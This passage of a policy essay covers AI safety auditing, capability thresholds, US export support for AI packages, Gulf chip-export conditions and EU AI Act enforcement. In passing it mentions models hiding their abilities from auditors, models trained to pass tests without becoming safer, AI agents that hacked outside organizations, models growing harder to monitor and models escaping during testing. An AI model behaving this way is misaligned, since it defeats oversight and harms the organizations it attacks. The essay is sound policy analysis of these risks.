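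Desai would let auditors do other business with the companies they audit if they disclose it and manage the conflict of interest, while the Forum would rule out any significant amount. A large accounting firm that also advises Google on taxes might therefore qualify to audit Google under Desai's approach but not under the Forum's. Desai also puts more weight on accreditation, and the Forum on technical expertise, so each side favors requirements that its own members are well placed to meet. A good audit probably needs both kinds of skill, since an accountant may miss signs that a model is hiding its abilities, and an AI researcher may overlook poor records of a company's safety decisions.

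### Who could write a common standard

NIST has the most experience with technical standards of any federal candidate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating these models for national security risks.

CAISI has no power to require a test or block a release, so it has relied on voluntary agreements to examine unreleased models, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In 2025, under its agreement with OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take control of it. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, and that same year it published an unfavorable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

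NIST could write a common minimum standard for the Accord, but its role in the Accord is unclear. Stan names five officials who attended the December meeting, none of them from NIST. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, both promotes AI exports and employs the people who test the models, much as the FAA until 1996 had to both promote aviation and keep it safe.

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It includes the two large companies missing from the Accord, but neither Nvidia nor xAI was among those six. The Forum publishes recommended methods for testing models, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Like CAST, it can help competitors learn from each other's mistakes. But it does not inspect or fine its members, and a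 company that disliked its standards could leave.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance fits the definition of a state-backed consortium better. Government ministries supported its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed its safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about their practices. These commitments overlap considerably with the Accord, although the American companies went further by promising outside audits.

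The alliance's commitments are voluntary, but Chinese companies also face binding rules. Since 2023 they have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. The regulator can keep a product off the market, which neither NIST nor the Frontier Model Forum can do. But much of the assessment concerns illegal or politically forbidden content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model would not help with a cyberattack or evade human control.

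Clayton may let industry leaders set up an American self-regulatory organization for AI safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Clayton knows the idea from leading the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2017 and 2020. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. This works because federal law requires most brokers to belong and requires the SEC to oversee the body's rules. Without such a law, a company expelled from an AI version could keep releasing models.

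### Why a common limit on capability is hard to measure

Even companies that want a common limit could disagree about what to measure. Suppose AI developers agreed not to pass a certain level of capability without first showing adequate safeguards. They would need a way to tell when a model had reached that level, and one candidate is a number called perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then

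perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that a model could not go below until its developer had shown its safeguards.

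The measure is a single number that takes little computation, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable in other ways. An auditor could check it much more easily than a promise of "robust" controls.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it misses much of what makes models capable. After a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks such as fixing software. This can make the model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at a perplexity limit could therefore spend more on reinforcement learning and release a more dangerous model with the same perplexity.

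A company could game the perplexity number just by changing how its software divides up text. Suppose a model gives a whole passage a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰. If the software splits the passage into 400 pieces, the perplexity is 2² = 4. If it splits it into 200 longer pieces, the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16, and the model looks much less capable although its prediction of the passage is no worse. The companies could prevent this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would also have to agree on the test passages and stop anyone from training a model to do badly on them.

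These weaknesses seem serious enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, though it could still be useful alongside tests of hacking, biology and other dangerous skills. Those tests cost more and are easier to dispute, and each company would have reason to prefer the ones that made its own models look safest. A limit based on perplexity alone would favor companies that relied more on reinforcement learning.

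Regulators would take part in this argument on an aviation committee, and the FAA could refuse to recognize a bad standard. The Accord's signers have promised only to meet regularly. They would also need legal advice before adopting any limit, because White House encouragement does not exempt them from antitrust law.

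## Whether export support would raise or lower AI safety requirements

A company that breaks the Accord faces no set penalty. The Commerce Department could impose one through the export program by no longer promoting companies that fail a safety standard. But the program exists to win sales for American companies, and that goal could also lead officials and companies to give safety less weight.

The program could weaken the testing for dangerous capabilities that companies do voluntarily, and the rules that buyer countries impose. It could not weaken a federal testing requirement, because federal law does not require developers to do this testing.

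### The case that support would raise requirements

Companies have no right to export support, so the government can attach conditions to it. The 2025 AI Action Plan told federal agencies to help with deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards," according to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Commerce could add tests for dangerous capabilities to those standards, and companies would have to pass them to get introductions or loans. The main weakness of this argument is that companies can avoid the conditions by selling abroad without the government's help, as American cloud companies did for years before the export program existed.

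Export licensing also gives officials information they would not otherwise get. The call for proposals requires each consortium to identify destinations, uses, users and technical features that could raise export-control issues. An official who learns that a package will help run a power grid can ask about the risks before the sale. But this information mostly concerns who will use the technology and where it might end up, so officials can't tell from it whether a model deceives its users. Applicants that don't yet know their customers may also give only preliminary details. The information then has to reach the right people, and the bureau that reviews licenses is separate from the agency that runs the export program. Even within the FAA, some test pilots knew about the redesigned MCAS while the office overseeing Boeing did not.

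Companies on the same government menu share a reputation. If one American package harmed hospital patients, buyers elsewhere might doubt every package that US officials had called "vetted." Partners in the same consortium have even more at stake, because the chip supplier could also lose its sale if there were a scandal over the model. The partners could refuse to work with a developer that would not show them its test results.

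That incentive is much weaker between consortia. Suppose a scandal would cost each of the 33 consortia $2 million. Preventing it would be worth $66 million to them together, but none would spend more than $2 million on it alone. Aircraft-exporting governments can also police each other's loans by reading the repayment terms, but a consortium has no right to inspect a competitor's model and usually can't tell how carefully the developer tested it.

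### The case that it would lower them

Commerce would have to judge the safety of products it was promoting, much as the FAA had to both promote and regulate aviation until 1996. An official who removed a package would make the program look less successful. The best reply is that Commerce must consult other departments about designations, and that its own Bureau of Industry and Security enforces strict rules on chips.

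However, the bureau's latest rule only partly supports that reply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Other parts of the government can evidently push for restrictions, but Commerce might not have written this one on its own. The administration had resisted such new rules until a scandal at Nvidia, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

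Competition on price and speed could also discourage testing. Suppose two consortia bid for a health ministry's contract, and one needs three extra months to test its model. If the ministry can't judge the quality of the tests, it sees only a later delivery date and perhaps a higher price. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports a warning from officials in Brussels that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without enough safety testing.

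Some buyers insist on safety when a failure would hurt them, as chip makers did with the equipment they bought. This pressure works best when the buyer has its own experts. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from a Washington think tank, describes "AI in a box" bundles that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei market to less technically sophisticated buyers. American consortia competing for those buyers would have trouble charging for better safety tests.

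Rivalry with China gives officials another reason not to refuse a package. Under the International Trade Administration's rules, an application is generally stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between US technology and technology from a country of concern. If Commerce withdrew a package from such a market, the buyer might choose Huawei instead, and the loss could last for decades. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the program, calls the choice of vendor "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place."

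But Commerce can promote another American consortium for the same deal, so it can remove one package without necessarily losing the sale to China. This makes it easier to punish one careless company than to enforce a standard that most American packages would fail. If 30 of the 33 consortia failed a new test, officials would face great pressure to relax it.

### When the threat of removal would work

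A simple model can show when a company would obey a safety condition. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the program. Let *C* be the yearly cost of complying, *p* the chance that Commerce catches a violation, and *V* the value the company loses if Commerce removes its package. A company that considers only money complies if

*C* < *pV*.

Suppose compliance costs $30 million and removal would cost the company $100 million. Cheating is then cheaper than complying if the chance of getting caught is below 30 percent. At 20 percent, the expected loss from cheating is $20 million, so the company saves money by cheating. At 50 percent, the expected loss is $50 million, so the company complies.

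This assumes that Commerce always removes a package after it catches a violation. If it does so only with probability *r*, the company complies if

*C* < *prV*.

| Chance of getting caught | Chance of removal once caught | Expected loss from cheating | Does the company spend $30 million to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 percent | $20 million | No |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | $50 million | Yes |
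| 50 percent | 50 percent | $25 million | No |
| 100 percent | 25 percent | $25 million | No |
| 100 percent | 0 percent | $0 | No |

If the chance of removal is below 30 percent, no amount of inspection will deter cheating, because cheating costs less than complying even when a company is certain to be caught. Commerce has published no procedure for inspecting a designated package or withdrawing a designation, so companies currently have little reason to expect either. Regulators can also be slow to impose penalties. Boeing missed some of its obligations under its 2015 settlement with the FAA, but the agency did not impose any of the extra penalties until 2021, when it required $5.4 million of a possible $24 million.

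The model also implies a limit on how demanding a voluntary program can be. If a standard cost $120 million a year and designation was worth $100 million, the company would leave the program even if Commerce caught every violation. It could then keep selling the same AI model abroad.

Real companies have other reasons to comply, such as avoiding lawsuits or accidents. But a company might train its model to do well on the required test without making it safer, and Commerce could not then detect a violation.

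### How much designation is worth

*V* is hard to estimate because it includes only the business a company would lose without designation.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could become "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway." They want the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, an essay from April 2026, explains how this could happen. Commerce lets companies choose their own target markets, and companies will tend to name places where they already expect to find customers and so need the government least.

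The essay's main example is a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea planned by the American developer Reflection AI and the Korean retail group Shinsegae. The Korean press called it the export program's first project, but American newspapers were more cautious, and the program had not yet formally opened. South Korea is a US ally with strong institutions, and technology deals there were already going ahead. The essay also cites Microsoft's business in Portugal and OpenAI's in Norway as evidence that commercial demand is often sufficient.

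Salesforce, which leads one of the designated consortia, is a similar case. According to Stan, the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Losing its place on the menu would not end those contracts. Suppose such a company earned $100 million a year from foreign deals and would have earned $90 million of that without the program. Removal would cost it $10 million, so it would not spend $30 million on compliance even if Commerce caught and removed every violator.

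Supporters of the program can point to places where American companies are losing. Huawei built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks, and Chinese companies often offer state-backed loans. In a poor country, a US loan or diplomatic visit might decide whether an American package is a serious option. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports plans for billions of dollars in financing from the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender. On a $1 billion loan, an interest rate one percentage point below market would save the borrower about $10 million in the first year.

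But designation only gives priority for referral to lenders, which is worth less than a loan. The bank was also already backing such projects. In 2025 it approved a $66.1 million guarantee for a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire.

Even groups sympathetic to American AI export programs think the incentives to participate need to be larger. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls for more incentives, more funding, and stronger security guarantees, though the guarantees are meant to keep adversaries from accessing or tampering with the technology.

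*An AI Exports Program Without a Map* rejects Commerce's approach but offers the best defense of it, which is that the department may be assembling packages first and planning to choose priority countries later. The new route for single deals fits that explanation because it starts from a particular foreign opportunity. The essay argues that a good strategy would have started with the contested markets. It also calls for Commerce to publish its reasons for each designation, which would help outsiders judge whether a deal needed government support.

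A safety condition would not necessarily be easier to enforce in markets where American support matters most. A company there has more to lose from removal, but Commerce also has more reason to fear that China will take the sale. Suppose designation is worth $10 million to a company in Norway, and Commerce would be 90 percent likely to remove the company for a violation. In Côte d'Ivoire, designation might be worth $80 million, but the chance of removal might be only 20 percent. Even if Commerce detected every violation, a company would expect to lose $9 million by cheating in Norway and $16 million in Côte d'Ivoire, so neither threat would be enough to enforce a standard that costs $30 million to meet.

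### Security conditions on chip exports

The US government has more experience setting conditions on AI chip exports than on model exports. Since 2025, it has imposed, dropped and partly restored several sets of conditions on chips.

| Date | Decision | Effect on security conditions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Would have set conditions on chip exports worldwide |
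| May 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce the rule | Older license requirements remain for the Gulf states |
| November 2025 | Commerce approves chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting terms apply |
| July 2026 | Commerce moves the UAE into a favored group of countries | The terms for the UAE end |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access to chips by Chinese companies | Data centers anywhere may need a license to serve them |
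| November 2026 | Commerce reaches a chip deal with Qatar | Access controls and customer checks apply |

The Diffusion Rule was the broadest attempt. It sorted countries into tiers and would have restricted both the most advanced models and chip sales to countries that Washington considered security risks. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe it as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage in deals with other countries. Commerce now has to balance much the same aims in the export program.

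The rule appeared five days before President Trump took office. That May, his Commerce Department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The department did not formally rescind it until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that the rule had "never been enforced." Its history therefore shows that a government can withdraw conditions before anyone has to meet them, but provides no evidence about whether worldwide conditions would have changed what companies did.

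In November 2025 the US Commerce Department licensed the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, a state-backed company in the UAE, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements." G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, which gave the US government leverage. Commerce reportedly also used that leverage to press the UAE to keep its investment promises, which were unrelated to security.

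Some analysts expected such terms to spread. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that writing down the standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American over Chinese technology, and that American security protocols would come with it. In this best case for conditional exports, buyers would accept stricter security to get better chips.

On July 14, 2026, about eight months after the approvals, Commerce lifted the license requirements for the UAE. Only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 by then, and the company could now buy far more without the earlier conditions. Limits on Chinese companies' remote access to UAE data centers also ended, because Commerce had imposed them through the licenses.

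The UAE apparently made no new security commitments in return. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight. Just Security's analysts suggest the administration wanted to revive investment and reward an ally in the Iran war. They also say financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner may have helped, but don't show that the ties caused the decision. They mention no inspection that found G42 had earned the change by following the rules.

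The November 2026 rule on remote access closed part of the gap because it applies to data centers "wherever located," including those in the UAE. It also covers data centers that start serving Chinese companies after receiving the chips, and data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. However, the rule does not appear to restore the other security and reporting terms from G42's licenses.

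Qatar's deal, announced the same month, includes the kind of security terms that the UAE no longer faces. The U.S. Department of Commerce values the chips at tens of billions of dollars, so Qatar has a strong reason to comply for now. It also has a reason to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and Just Security expected other Gulf states to do so.

These conditions show that the government can make exports depend on security when officials see a threat from China. They are weak evidence that it would do the same for dangerous model behavior, which gives no rival country an obvious advantage. The UAE's case also suggests that a buyer's risk of losing access can depend more on diplomacy than on following the rules.

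### The EU's rules as a condition of sale

A buyer country can require tests that the exporting country doesn't. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document how they built a model and give information to businesses that build products with it. Developers of models powerful enough to pose what the law calls "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. These developers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

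An American consortium that included such a model would have to meet these requirements to sell it in Germany, even though Commerce doesn't ask for the model tests or the incident reports. The EU's role resembles that of EASA, which can refuse an aircraft that the FAA has approved. But EASA can rely on much of the FAA's work, while the EU has no similar work to rely on for AI models because no US agency certifies them.

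Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU law, although they may use other methods. DO-178C has a similar role in aviation. The code has more force than the Accord because it is backed by a legal duty.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3 percent is €600 million. If compliance cost €30 million, the expected fine would equal that cost when the chance of receiving the full fine was 5 percent. With a fine of €60 million, the chance would have to be 50 percent.

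Detection may be the weak point in enforcement. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees for one company and still missed the danger of MCAS. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has also been criticized for slow and poorly resourced enforcement.

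The Commission did begin quickly. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. In November it asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

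These questions go further than what the Accord requires companies to answer. But in an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow them up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signers also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power. Without that capacity, the Commission could accept a developer's judgment much as EASA accepted Boeing's.

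The investigations have also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. A rule tied to sales works best when the danger comes from the product sold. If an unreleased model in a California laboratory breaks into a European company's computers, threatening to keep it off the European market comes too late to prevent the break-in.

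European rules could still raise requirements elsewhere. A developer that sells the same model everywhere pays for many tests only once, so a buyer in Kenya could benefit from tests done for Europe. But the developer would not have to show that buyer the results. It could also sell Europe a more restricted version or delay the European release.

US export support could work against such rules. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, describes the AI Action Plan as having a "staunchly anti-regulatory stance," and the US government has opposed international AI regulation. Diplomats who promote an American package could also ask the buyer to drop a testing rule that delays the sale. The EU could refuse because its market is large, but a government that needs an American loan for its first large data center has much less bargaining power.
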